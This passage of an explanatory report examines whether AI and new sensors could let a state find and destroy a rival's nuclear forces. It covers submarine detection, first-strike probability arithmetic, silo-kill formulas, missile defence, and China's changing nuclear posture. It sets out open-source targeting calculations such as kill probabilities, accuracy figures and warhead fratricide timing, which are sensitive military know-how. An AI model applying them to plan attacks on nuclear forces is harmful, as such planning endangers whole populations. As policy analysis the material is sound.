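A vessel may also produce a magnetic signal, because its waves create a faint magnetic pattern, as natural waves do. *Vessel Length Estimation from Magnetic Wake Signature* (2025) argues that a sufficiently precise magnetometer could detect a distant vessel from this pattern. Because the pattern comes from the waves, a deep, slow submarine should produce very little of it.

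Lidar, which sends out laser pulses and measures the reflected light, can look below the surface in clear water. Chinese scientists described a planned satellite mission, Guanlan, as a step towards a "transparent ocean", but this was a goal that measurements had not yet shown to be achievable. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine 10 metres wide three times as it passed over. At 1 joule per pulse, the laser would need 2 kilowatts of power. If each pulse lit a spot 10 metres wide, the satellite would search about 250 square kilometres an hour, roughly a fifth of what the aircraft in the first example could cover. Clouds would also block the light, and they cover 50% to nearly 80% of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

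### Chokepoints and ports

An adversary can avoid most of the search by waiting where a submarine has to pass. The Miyako Strait is about 250 km wide. If each seabed array could detect slow submarines 30 km away, five arrays would span it. If the range were 5 km, it would take 25. Either would be far more practical than a sensor grid across an ocean. A submarine that hurries through the strait will also make more noise than it does on patrol.

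The arrays show only that a submarine has passed, so another vessel or aircraft still has to follow it. An enemy could jam the arrays or cut their cables. Missile submarines can also stay on their own side of the barrier, as the Soviet Deltas did, if their missiles have enough range.

A navy that trails a submarine from port does not have to search for it later. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were not so loud that the United States could be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun. He therefore wanted an American submarine to follow each one whenever it left on patrol.

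Covertly trailing a quiet submarine is difficult. Passive sonar gives only the target's direction, so the trailing submarine has to manoeuvre more than the target, often at higher speed, without becoming easier to hear. Stefanick considers covert trailing unreliable when the trailing submarine is neither faster nor quieter than the target. Trailing would also occupy scarce attack submarines. Assigning ten to each country's bastions, as in the search example, would take 20 of the 50 that the United States had in 2022. The navy would also want those submarines to protect aircraft carriers or fight Chinese ships near Taiwan.

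Even so, chokepoints and trailing are a more serious danger than an open-ocean search, especially for countries with few submarines. If an adversary has an 80% chance of keeping track of any one boat, it has the same chance of tracking the entire force at sea when only one boat is out. With five boats at sea, the chance of tracking all of them falls to 33%, and with ten to 11%, assuming the chances are independent. A small fleet may also have only one base to watch, and an adversary can follow a noisy boat from farther away. A single surviving submarine may or may not be enough to deter an attack.

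The United States is in a much better position than China or Russia because its missile submarines are very quiet and its bases have direct access to the open ocean. Chinese and Russian bases are close to American allies.

### Hunting the hunters

Defenders can search for the attack submarine while it searches for their missile submarine. If their sensors' detection rate is twice the attack submarine's, they have a two-in-three chance of finding it first. They can improve those odds by adding sensors. A missile submarine can also lead a suspected follower past hidden sensors, a tactic Cold War analysts called *delousing*.

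Decoys can be as simple as an underwater loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine. At long range, shallow water removes some of the high frequencies that might expose the recording as fake. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises an underwater drone, the Surrogat, that imitates a submarine and has a range of 1,400 km, but outsiders cannot confirm how well it works. Generative AI could make decoy sounds more varied, but Stefanick expects only a modest gain because ordinary recordings are already useful.

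AI for submarine detection may also be more useful to a defender near home. Fixed sensors can record the same waters for years, and the defender knows where its own ships were, which makes the recordings much better training data. The defender can also use active sonar freely and lay mines along likely approaches. A foreign submarine has to stay quiet and can't easily bring in more sensors.

However, the difficult water hampers the defenders too. In the Yellow Sea, one active sonar had a typical detection range of only 3.5 to 5 km, so protecting a large bastion would take many sensors. Stefanick expects defenders to detect small drones well enough to prevent them from secretly mapping much of a bastion's defences. But according to Zhang and colleagues, the US Coast Guard acknowledged in 2026 that conventional methods cannot reliably detect, track or stop small underwater drones. Such drones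 would struggle to follow a missile submarine for long, but they might reveal which routes it uses when leaving port.

### Will the oceans become transparent?

People have predicted the end of submarine stealth before. The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology* describes a "transparent oceans anxiety" in Western writing of the 1970s and 1980s. It warns that analysts have waited decades for a breakthrough, but predicts that digital technology will gradually make detection more reliable.

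Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2015) reported the view of Bryan Clark, an influential former submariner, that low-frequency sonar, flashing LEDs and greater computing power were making submarines much easier to find. In 2023 Clark and Timothy Walton warned that better enemy defences could stop American submarines from tracking Russian missile submarines. The two views are compatible because the hunting submarines would also lose their stealth.

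*Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020), an Australian National University study, made the boldest forecast. It estimated an 80% chance that the oceans would become transparent by the 2050s, meaning that sensors could detect large underwater objects such as submarines. The estimate rose to 88% if methods of avoiding detection made no progress, and fell to 71% if the searcher had no geographical advantage.

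Those percentages are much less certain than they look. Bradbury and colleagues started each question at 50%, then adjusted it using their own judgements and 16 publications. One of these was a study of shark DNA in seawater, which they took as evidence that new sensors would very likely be able to detect the next generation of quiet submarines, although detecting traces of sharks is very different from tracking a submarine. They also relied on a 2019 article by Owen Cote, a specialist in antisubmarine warfare, for the opinion that submarines would probably still be able to avoid detection. They acknowledged that their numbers could give a false sense of precision.

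The study's broader argument is stronger. During the Cold War, submarine designers could concentrate on reducing noise. A future network might combine sound with magnetism, heat, chemical traces and particles from the reactor, and suppressing all of these at once would be much harder. But the network would have to cover a huge area, and the study did not calculate how many sensors that would take or what they would cost.

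Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable retaliatory force for at least 20 years and calls American ones at sea "essentially invulnerable". An ocean-wide sensor network would be visible long before it was complete, giving other countries time to prepare decoys and jamming. The 2026 tests of sound recognition and thermal wakes support Stefanick's forecast in the short term, because background noise limited both. The case is weaker for China than for the United States, since it depends partly on Chinese defences that no enemy has tested and on the United States not trailing every Chinese boat from the start.

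The two forecasts predict different outcomes as well as different dates. An ocean could be transparent in Bradbury and colleagues' sense if sensors occasionally detected submarines, but an attacker would need to know where the submarines were when it struck. Bradbury and colleagues chose the 2050s because the next generation of missile submarines will enter service from the 2030s. A government could therefore buy submarines that were safe when they entered service but became vulnerable before they retired.

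## What would a disarming first strike need beyond finding the weapons?

An attacker that knew the position of every launcher and submarine would still have to destroy them before they fired, and then deal with any it missed. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six requirements: the attacker must prevent the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept the missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

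The attacks also have to happen almost simultaneously. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, points out that an attack on mobile weapons may take time to unfold, which would warn the victim that a wider attack was under way. Silo missiles would then be the hardest to destroy before launch, because their crews can fire within minutes of an order.

Some of the requirements can substitute for one another. A strong missile defence makes up for a few missed launchers, and a victim whose command system has failed may be unable to use weapons that survived. The average number of warheads that land on the attacker is roughly

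N × (1 − k) × c × (1 − d)

where N is the number of warheads the victim starts with, k is the chance that the strike destroys each one, c is the chance that a surviving crew receives a valid order to fire, and d is the chance that defences stop each warhead.

### The arithmetic of missing one

If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, five survive on average. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. The table gives the chance of destroying every launcher in forces of different sizes.

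| Chance of destroying each launcher | 10 launchers | 100 launchers | 400 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 67% |

Missile defences and attacks on the command system improve the attacker's odds. Suppose that the strike destroys 95% of 100 single-warhead missiles, that 30% of the surviving crews never receive an order, and that defences stop half of the missiles the other crews fire. The average number of warheads that land falls from 5 to 1.75, and the chance that none lands rises from 0.6% to about 17%. For a 90% chance that none lands, the attacker would have to cut the average to about 0.1.

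### When failures come together

These figures are calculated as if each miss were independent of the others. In a real attack, a decoy that fooled the recognition software in one valley would probably fool it in the next, and blinding one satellite could hide every launcher beneath it. If a single launch order got through in time, an entire silo force could launch before it was hit.

In the extreme case of linked failures, the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying all 100 launchers and a 5% chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors is still five, but the chance of complete success rises from 0.6% to 95%. The risk of disaster rises too, since there is a one in 20 chance that all 100 launchers survive, whereas with separate failures the chance that even 15 or more survive is less than one in a thousand.

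A milder version is more realistic. Suppose the attacker can destroy each of 100 launchers with 99% probability, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the victim has a decoy method that cuts this to 50%. The chance of destroying every launcher falls only slightly, from 37% to 33%. But if the decoys work, about 50 launchers survive, and buying better missiles would not change that.

Firing a second warhead at each target helps only if the second can succeed where the first failed. If an attacker has a 4% chance of having the wrong position for each of 100 launchers, and each warhead has a 1% chance of malfunctioning, one warhead per launcher destroys about 95% of them on average. Two per launcher destroy only 96%, because both go to the same wrong place, and the chance of destroying all 100 rises from 0.6% to 1.7%. If malfunctions had caused all the failures, the second warhead would have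 raised that chance to 78%. More warheads can fix most failures against silos, because silos don't move, but they can't fix most failures against mobile launchers and submarines.

### Accuracy against hardened targets

Lieber and Press (2017) argue that accurate missiles have largely undone the protection of hardening, and that remote sensing is now undoing concealment.

The argument about hardening uses formulas that nuclear analysts have relied on for decades. The chance that a working warhead explodes close enough to destroy its target is

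1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

where R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the target, and CEP (circular error probable) is the radius within which half the warheads land. Multiplying by the missile's reliability gives the chance of a kill. Lieber and Press assume a silo that can withstand a pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch and, to begin with, missiles that work 80% of the time.

They calculate that one warhead from an American Minuteman III missile had a 54% chance of destroying such a silo in 1985, when the missile's CEP was 183 metres, and a 74% chance in 2017, when the CEP was 120 metres. The formula reproduces both figures if R is about 233 metres. Reducing the CEP to 60 metres would raise the chance only to 80%, because malfunctions would cause almost all the remaining failures.

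Submarine missiles improved much more, from 9% in 1985 to 80% for the most powerful warhead in 2017. The policy brief in International Security gives the 2017 figure as about 90%, which is consistent with the higher reliability that Lieber and Press consider realistic for modern missiles.

Attackers used to have trouble sending more than two warheads to one silo because one warhead's explosion can destroy the next, a problem planners call fratricide. To avoid the explosion itself, warheads must arrive at least three to five seconds apart. An explosion near the ground also throws up dust that forms a cloud after six to eight seconds, takes about 20 minutes to settle, and can wreck any warhead that flies through it. The cloud protects a silo only if the warhead that created it missed. That rarely happens with accurate warheads, and missiles that malfunction usually cause no explosion near the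 target, so Lieber and Press argue that an attacker can now add a third warhead.

Lieber and Press describe two more improvements. A new fuse measures whether the warhead will land short or long and changes the height of the explosion to compensate, which roughly triples the number of American submarine warheads that are effective against silos. Crews can also reassign a failed missile's target to another missile within minutes, though Lieber and Press do not know whether American war plans use this. The table shows some of their results.

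| Attack | Survivors of 100 mobile-missile shelters | Survivors of 200 silos |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 Minuteman III, two warheads per target | 8 | 42 |
| Trident II with its larger warhead, two per target, failed missiles replaced | 0 | 0 |
| Trident II with its larger warhead, three per target | 0 | 0 |
| Trident II with its smaller warhead and the new fuse, two per target | 0 | 1 |

The zeros are average numbers of surviving silos, rounded to whole numbers. If each warhead works 90% of the time and always destroys its silo when it works, all three warheads aimed at a silo will fail one time in a thousand. Across 200 silos, that averages 0.2 survivors, which rounds to zero even though there is an 18% chance that at least one silo survives. The attack would also use 600 warheads. Lieber and Press say that the model leaves out launch on warning, the quality of the attacker's intelligence and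 the skill of its forces, and that it is better evidence of a trend than of any particular arsenal's vulnerability.

Better accuracy could also weaken the nuclear taboo, because a more accurate weapon can have a smaller yield. A weapon can destroy a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch, while exploding high enough to avoid most fallout, only if its yield is 0.35 kilotons or less. Lieber and Press simulated attacks on five imaginary hardened sites in North Korea. In the simulation, ten 455-kiloton warheads exploding at ground level killed millions of people across the peninsula. Twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs killed vastly fewer, about as many as a conventional operation would, provided the sites were outside cities.

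In both attacks, each site had a better than 95% chance of being destroyed. At exactly 95%, the chance of destroying all five would be 77%. The small weapons were bombs, which aircraft would have to carry to the target. That takes much longer than a missile flight, so at present the attack that kills the fewest civilians is too slow to beat launch on warning. Lieber and Press think a 5-kiloton missile warhead could destroy a silo if half of such warheads landed within about 50 metres of their target, but by their calculation it would have to explode low enough to cause fallout.

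### Sensing against hidden targets

Lieber and Press have less direct evidence about concealment. They describe a wider range of sensors that watch for longer, record sharper detail and transmit it faster, but they test the combined effect only on North Korea's roads. Drones circling outside the country could see 54% of the road network, and stealthy drones inside it could reach and identify targets along 84%, if they survived and had five minutes to get into position. Together they covered 97%. The frequent satellite passes in the estimate depended on allies sharing their radar satellites. *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*, Lieber and Press's shorter version for physicists, gives an interval of up to 90 minutes between passes with existing American satellites alone.

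Covering 97% of roads falls far short of destroying 99.9% of launchers. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, largely accepts the trends but notes that, according to the original article's own footnote, the North Korean results do not carry over to countries as big as Russia and China. Ludvik also observes that the evidence of submarines' vulnerability comes from the Cold War and does not show how vulnerable they are now.

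Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT were more critical in a letter to Physics and Society (2018). They accepted the calculations about silos but saw limited strategic importance in them, because governments had known for decades that silos were vulnerable and had put weapons on submarines and trucks partly for that reason. They also objected that the discussion of sensors listed only trends that favoured the searcher and didn't consider how hiders might improve. Lieber and Press replied that mobile missiles and bombers also spend much of their time in hardened shelters, and that command posts are hardened too. That is a good answer for a surprise attack in peacetime, but it doesn't apply once the launchers have left their shelters.

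Lieber and Press also give reasons to expect searchers to overcome hiders' countermeasures. Searchers tend to be richer, and hiders must defeat many sensors at once. A countermeasure can also create a new weakness. For example, a launcher crew that keeps radio silence is harder to locate but easier to cut off from its commanders. Hiders can also be slow to adapt. The Soviet navy took more than a decade to respond after learning that the Americans were following its submarines. These points support the claim that hiding is getting harder, but they do not show that it has become, or will become, nearly impossible, as a disarming strike requires.

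### Limiting damage from China

An attacker could settle for reducing the damage it suffers, a strategy known as damage limitation. *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (Glaser and Fetter, 2016) examines this strategy for a war between the United States and China. MAD, or mutual assured destruction, is the condition in which each side can devastate the other even after being attacked. The United States would strike Chinese nuclear forces on land and at sea, attack the command system that would order a launch, and use missile defences against the surviving warheads. These are the three factors in the formula above. Lieber and Press count Glaser and Fetter among the scholars who consider a true first-strike capability unattainable.

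Glaser returned to the question with newer studies of small satellites, machine learning, cyber weapons and quantum technology. In *The End of MAD?*, Glaser (2025) concludes that American prospects for damage limitation are "poor and declining".

The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang offers a different reply, agreeing that China's force has been vulnerable. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled how China could have retaliated after a Soviet strike in 1984 or an American strike in 2000 or 2010, and found retaliation "far from assured" in every case. No one attacked, however, and Wu infers that China needs very little to feel that it can deter an enemy. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu calls the principle "first strike uncertainty", meaning that China does not have to guarantee retaliation as long as no attacker can be confident of preventing it. In a talk at an American nuclear weapons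 laboratory, Wu (2019) judged it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity.

In a more recent CSIS model of a strike on China's silos, none of the present silos survive. By 2035, at most two or three missiles would survive, even if China fills its new silo fields with armed missiles. As described earlier, CSIS estimated that up to 22 mobile launchers on high alert would survive a strike in the 2030s, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

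Missile defence would be far more effective against three warheads than against 30. The United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, each with a 55% chance of success, according to a longer version of Pimpale's 2026 argument on the blog pimpale. Against three single-warhead missiles, it could fire 14 interceptors at each and would almost certainly stop them all, if the interceptors failed independently. Against 30 warheads, it could fire two at some and one at the rest, and about ten would get through. One good decoy could defeat many interceptors at once, so even the result for three missiles is optimistic. On these figures, China's ability to retaliate from land depends heavily on getting its launchers out of their garrisons before an attack.

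An attacker would still need enough warheads to destroy the silos. Using three against each of China's 320 new silos would take 960 warheads, more than half the number the United States had deployed in 2019.

### Why AI may not be enough

In 2025 Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, argued in Foreign Affairs that AI would probably not end mutual vulnerability. On the podcast 80,000 Hours, they said that AI would help with every part of a disarming strike, but that the attacker would have to succeed at every part at once, without a rehearsal, against an enemy that is adapting.

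A disarming first strike would also have to disable the command system, which is hard to do for long. The American system has more than 150 components, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. British submarine captains carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to open if they judge that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if it detected that the leadership was gone. Such arrangements ultimately keep c in the formula close to 1, though retaliation may come later.

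Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to affect command systems, and suggests it might give the attacker time to find and strike the remaining weapons. But the attacker would probably need lasting access to the victim's network, which the victim might discover and interpret as the start of a war. The attacker could also test its malicious software only on a copy of a network it had never fully seen.

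Missile defence has similar problems. Software can improve tracking and help tell warheads from decoys, but the victim controls what the decoys look like and can disguise its missile tests to mislead the software. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles, but not Russia's. A country facing a perfect missile defence could still use other delivery systems, such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that supposedly has a range of thousands of miles.

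This reasoning depends on the targeted country noticing the danger in time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge that a country would almost certainly notice a rival's new network of ocean sensors or interceptors, but might never learn that the rival's software had begun to extract far more from data it already collected. The risk depends on how quickly AI progress turns into military advantage compared with how quickly other countries adapt. If AI went from below human ability to far above it within months, there could be a dangerous period before other countries caught up. Even then, Winter-Levy expects testing, planning and bureaucracy to slow the attacker down.

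### What a large lead in AI research might change

Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could make one affordable. By the mid-2030s, a country with a large lead in AI could automate most of the design, integration and paperwork in its aerospace industry. It could then build thousands of radar and laser satellites to search for submarines and launchers, more precise missiles, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival still paid the old prices. The longer essay puts the number of interceptors at about 100,000 and estimates that the leader could finish preparing within two to five years of gaining a sufficient lead.

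A surprise attack in peacetime, which the essay describes as the most feasible kind, would catch the launchers in garrison and most submarines in port. Submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories could travel 2,000 km in ten minutes, less than the 15 minutes or more that Pimpale thinks leaders need to assess an attack and order a reply. Targets farther inland would have more warning.

The central idea is the cost-exchange ratio, meaning how much one side must spend to cancel out a weapon the other side adds. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender loses the arms race. The defender would win if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, but that is a hundredfold cut, and the same article predicts that AI will reduce military costs by "an order of magnitude", or tenfold. After a tenfold cut, an interceptor would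 cost $1 million, the same as the missile, but an attacker defending against retaliation would need several interceptors for each missile because some would miss and most of those in orbit would be over the wrong part of the Earth.

Even a tenfold cut in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development, 21–22% on administration and sales, and 31–51% on production. If AI made everything but production free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. To reach a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by 68–80%, even though they include materials, welding and assembly. Mass production would help by spreading design costs over many more units. Pimpale gives the example of star trackers, which measure the direction a satellite is pointing. They can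 sell for over $100,000 but contain perhaps a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

The leading country would also have to keep its lead in AI until its preparations were finished. The longer essay estimated that the United States was about seven months ahead of China. If preparations take at least two years, China would reach the same level of AI with most of the work still to do, unless the United States used AI to speed up its AI research and extended its lead, which Pimpale thinks is possible. A rival would also notice the preparations, because launching 100,000 interceptors in two to five years would require putting 55 to 137 into orbit every day. Pimpale expects the rival to respond by building more weapons, but thinks each one would cost more to add than to neutralise.

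Some physical obstacles would remain however much the attacker spent. Pimpale expects satellites with lidar to detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Stefanick estimates that one such satellite could sweep 250 square kilometres an hour, so sweeping a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres once an hour would take 40,000 of them overhead at the same time. Pimpale concedes that satellites could reveal submarines only briefly and that underwater drones would have to follow them. The argument is stronger for silos and for launchers in garrison, where the attacker mainly needs numbers, speed and precision.

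### Why the answer differs by arsenal

The United States has the safest force. An enemy that destroyed all 400 silo missiles would still face missile submarines, each of which can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. If eight were at sea and an attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each, it would have only a 43% chance of destroying them all. Russia has silos, submarines and mobile launchers, so an attacker would have to solve three different problems at once. Its submarines are easier to find than American ones, but the Princeton physicist von Hippel noted in *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"* (2017) that Russia was sending more of them to sea and more of its mobile missiles into the field. He suggested this was one reason Lieber and Press had become more cautious since 2006, when they wrote that Russia could no longer count on a survivable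 deterrent.

China is in between. It is vulnerable to a surprise attack in peacetime but much less so once its launchers are dispersed, and it has the money and industry to keep adding weapons.

North Korea's force is the most exposed. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of ten launchers would destroy all ten 60% of the time. American interceptors would also have a fair chance of stopping a small number of missiles. Firing four interceptors at each of ten warheads would stop all ten warheads about 66% of the time. Both figures assume that each failure is independent of the others.

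But those odds assume that the attacker knows there are ten launchers. If North Korea had hidden two more in an undiscovered tunnel, greater accuracy would not help destroy them. Lieber and Press had to invent the locations in their simulation because they had no unclassified information about where North Korea stores its weapons. And interceptors that protect American cities from intercontinental missiles would not protect Seoul or Tokyo, which North Korea can reach with shorter-range missiles.

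### How much would be enough?

Analysts disagree about how many surviving warheads deter an attack. Press describes optimists who think the possibility of losing a couple of cities is enough, and pessimists who want retaliation to be certain and far larger because they think deterrence has to work even against an enraged or desperate enemy. Press adds that nuclear-armed governments have nearly always chosen the pessimistic standard for their own forces, and that China was long an exception but is now changing. Von Hippel argues that only a few warheads would gravely damage a large country. Glaser thinks tens or low hundreds could destroy a society.

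Supporters of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy says damage limitation has long been US government policy but has less support among academics, most of whom think a strike destroying 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons would still end in catastrophe for the United States. Engineering can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on what a leader would be willing to lose.

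The decision to strike first also depends on what the leader expects to happen otherwise. Suppose that five enemy warheads would land after a first strike, and 100 would land if the leader waited to be struck. A leader who cared only about the average number of warheads landing at home would strike first if the chance of an enemy attack seemed higher than 5%. The chance is far lower in peacetime, but a frightened government might well put it higher in a severe crisis. That is why, in Glaser's summary of Cold War research, all-out war was most likely to begin when one side believed the other was preparing a large attack. The calculation leaves out the people the strike would kill in the other country. It also treats five warheads that are sure to land as equal to a one-in-20 chance that all 100 will, though few leaders would regard those as the same risk.

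A leader would have trouble knowing which of those risks applied. As with warning software, it would take about 300 trials in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a method fails no more than once in 100. An attacker can practise part of the operation. Press notes that the United States rehearsed by following Soviet submarines on patrol, and that it is probably doing similar things today. But an attacker cannot rehearse against decoys that the enemy is saving for a war, or try out the whole strike even once. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with 100% certainty would believe it and be sure enough to act.

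Leaders have chosen not to strike even when their odds of success were much better. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Ludvik found that stronger powers considered disarming strikes on small nuclear arsenals in several crises but never carried one out. Ludvik attributes this to the weaker states' conventional forces and alliances, geography and moral norms, as well as fear of nuclear retaliation. The non-nuclear restraints will matter more if small arsenals become easier to destroy.

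## How are nuclear states responding to the fear of being found?

Governments buy weapons and write launch procedures with a disarming strike in mind, although none has ever carried one out against a nuclear arsenal. They base these decisions on what they believe an enemy's sensors can do, or may soon do, so a mistaken belief can change a nuclear force as much as a correct one.

A government that wants 20 missiles to survive an attack, and thinks a fifth of its launchers would escape, needs 100 launchers. If it lowers that estimate to a tenth because of news about better radar satellites, it needs 200. If the new estimate is wrong and a fifth would still escape, 40 would survive. A rival can count the launchers but can't be sure why they are there. If it aims two warheads at each, it now wants 400 warheads instead of 200.

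### From a belief to a posture

According to CSIS's *Advanced Situational Awareness and Implications for Integrated Deterrence*, the United States should expect rivals to respond to its improving surveillance by enlarging their forces, as China is doing; developing weapons that evade detection, as Russia is doing; and preparing to jam or destroy the sensors, as both are doing.

A government can also change how it operates the weapons it already has, which is usually quicker than building more. If it keeps warheads on its missiles in peacetime, it saves hours in a crisis. But its rival can no longer treat the movement of warheads out of storage as an early sign of trouble.

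Launch on warning makes concealment less important. A rival gains less by attacking missiles that may already have been launched, but its own safety depends on the radars and software of the country that owns them. Dispersing launchers early protects them from a strike on their garrisons, though foreign analysts may mistake it for war preparations.

A leader who fears losing contact with the nuclear forces can delegate launch authority, so that lower-level commanders can retaliate without a new order. This makes an attack on the capital less effective, but more people could start a nuclear war by mistake, and a ceasefire agreed with the leader might not reach every commander.

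A state may fear for its nuclear weapons even when its rival is not looking for them. CSIS gives the example of North Korea, which might treat an American surveillance aircraft in its airspace as a threat to its mobile missiles, whatever the aircraft's mission, and prepare to use them early.

### What has China built?

In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) at the Federation of American Scientists estimate that China has about 620 warheads. They rely on satellite photographs, official statements and private conversations with officials. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would require about 95 new ones a year, but it also reported that production slowed in 2024.

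The table lists the main changes and how each affects an enemy's ability to find the weapons. The figures come from Kristensen and colleagues, who take some of them from the Pentagon.

| Change | State of the programme | Effect on concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for solid-fuel missiles | 320 in three desert fields, over 100 of them probably loaded | None, because silos are easy to find |
| Silos for older liquid-fuel missiles | Rising from 18 to 48 | None |
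| Mobile launchers | Seven brigades with a model that drives better off-road | Harder to predict where they will go |
| Missile submarines | Six, with more under construction | Good only if they are quiet |
| Early-warning satellites | Probably five by early 2025 | None, but missiles could leave before impact |

Most of the new long-range launchers are therefore silos, the easiest kind to find. This is an odd choice for a government worried mainly about detection, unless it has concluded that hiding is no longer enough. Silos force an attacker to use up warheads, and their missiles can be launched quickly if warning comes in time. The three fields are also beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, which suggests that China was worried about precision weapons too.

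China's submarine practice shows a clearer concern with detection. When its missile submarines are in the South China Sea, warships and aircraft that can track foreign submarines usually accompany them. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the early boats of the current class were about a hundred times louder than the quietest American or Russian submarines, though the newer boats are probably quieter.

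China is also fitting the submarines with a missile that has a range of about 10,000 km. From the Bohai Sea, close to Beijing, the missile could reach the northwestern United States, but the submarines would still have to sail past Japan to hit Washington, D.C. The Soviet Union made a similar change in the 1970s.

### Is China moving to launch on warning?

The Pentagon thinks China is preparing to launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming missiles land. As evidence, it points to China's warning satellites and its new silos, whose solid-fuel missiles can launch quickly. It also cites exercises in which the Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles, practises responding to warning of an attack. In a November 2021 exercise, organisers told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes. The standard drill was to evacuate,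 but the commander ordered the crews to fire their missiles before the enemy's arrived.

Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious. Chinese accounts of the exercise did not specify whether the battalion had nuclear or conventional missiles. China may only want to disperse its forces and be able to launch quickly in a crisis. It has planned for decades to fire its older missiles before an enemy could destroy them.

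China probably keeps nearly all of its warheads apart from its missiles, which is stronger evidence against a complete shift to launch on warning. Crews would first have to fit the warheads, probably during a crisis. President Xi Jinping also removed the Rocket Force's commanders in 2023 after a corruption investigation, and US intelligence later reported that some silo lids did not open properly. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that Xi would normally hand warheads to a force he has purged.

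China's official statements don't make clear whether it would launch before incoming missiles land. According to Saalman, the government said in a November 2025 white paper that it was developing "strategic early warning" and "rapid response". The Arms Control Association reported that the government also repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first and to keep them at the "minimum level" needed for security, while US intelligence alleged that a third of the new silos held missiles. In April 2026 China told a treaty conference that it would strike back if it "suffers a nuclear attack". That wording suggests it would wait for an explosion, but a government could also decide that an attack begins when the missiles take off.

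China's silos give it a strong incentive to launch early. In the strike model from CSIS, no missile in a Chinese silo would now survive an American attack, so China could use those missiles only by launching them before the attack landed. There is good evidence that China is building the ability to launch on warning, but much weaker evidence that its leaders have decided to rely on it.

### What do Chinese researchers fear?

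Chris Buckley, the New York Times's chief China correspondent, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese military and civilian studies and interviewed experts and former US officials for the paper's November 2026 investigation. According to Stanciuc, Chinese researchers fear that AI will help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. The US lead in advanced chips adds to their worry. *中620枚核彈頭難保？*, a Chinese-language account of the investigation from 世界新聞網, reports that China's Rocket Force is also watching US Strategic Command's plans to use AI in decision-making.

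The review is good evidence that Chinese specialists take the danger seriously. But La Nouvelle Tribune points out that the review reports fears and forecasts, does not show that AI can already find mobile or hidden Chinese missiles, and includes no official statement from Beijing. Published summaries don't give the share of studies in which each fear appears. Some of the research also concerns China's own attack plans, such as using AI to help missiles get past enemy defences.

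In a February 2026 study for SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, Saalman surveyed official documents, and then technical, media and industry reports, to find where China, India and the United States had brought AI into their nuclear policies and equipment. The United States had published by far the most official material. China was a "distant second", so most of the evidence about Chinese thinking comes from academics.

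The most detailed argument in the survey comes from a 2018 report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They argued that AI could cause instability by making retaliation less credible, even if retaliation remained possible. They wrote that American progress in tracking mobile launchers had increased concern in China and Russia. A defender could attack the enemy's sensors, generate data to fool its software, or use deception to hide its forces. But Chen and Zhu warned that these measures could cause misjudgement, and that leaders might have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

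Saalman also found that Chinese academics draw heavily on Western research and writing about AI. Those who warn that AI could expose mobile launchers may therefore be repeating an American argument rather than reporting the Chinese military's own conclusions. If so, 100 such studies would contain far fewer than 100 independent judgements.

Some Chinese specialists are sceptical of the threat. The Jamestown Foundation cites a 2020 article arguing that drones with conventional explosives could not destroy reinforced silos, and that launchers in mountain caves and submarines in large oceans would remain hard to hunt. Others think cheap underwater drones could watch the narrow waters that submarines must pass through. A researcher at Beijing's University of International Relations considers this especially worrying for China, which has fewer and less capable submarines than other nuclear powers.

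### How much of the build-up is about surveillance?

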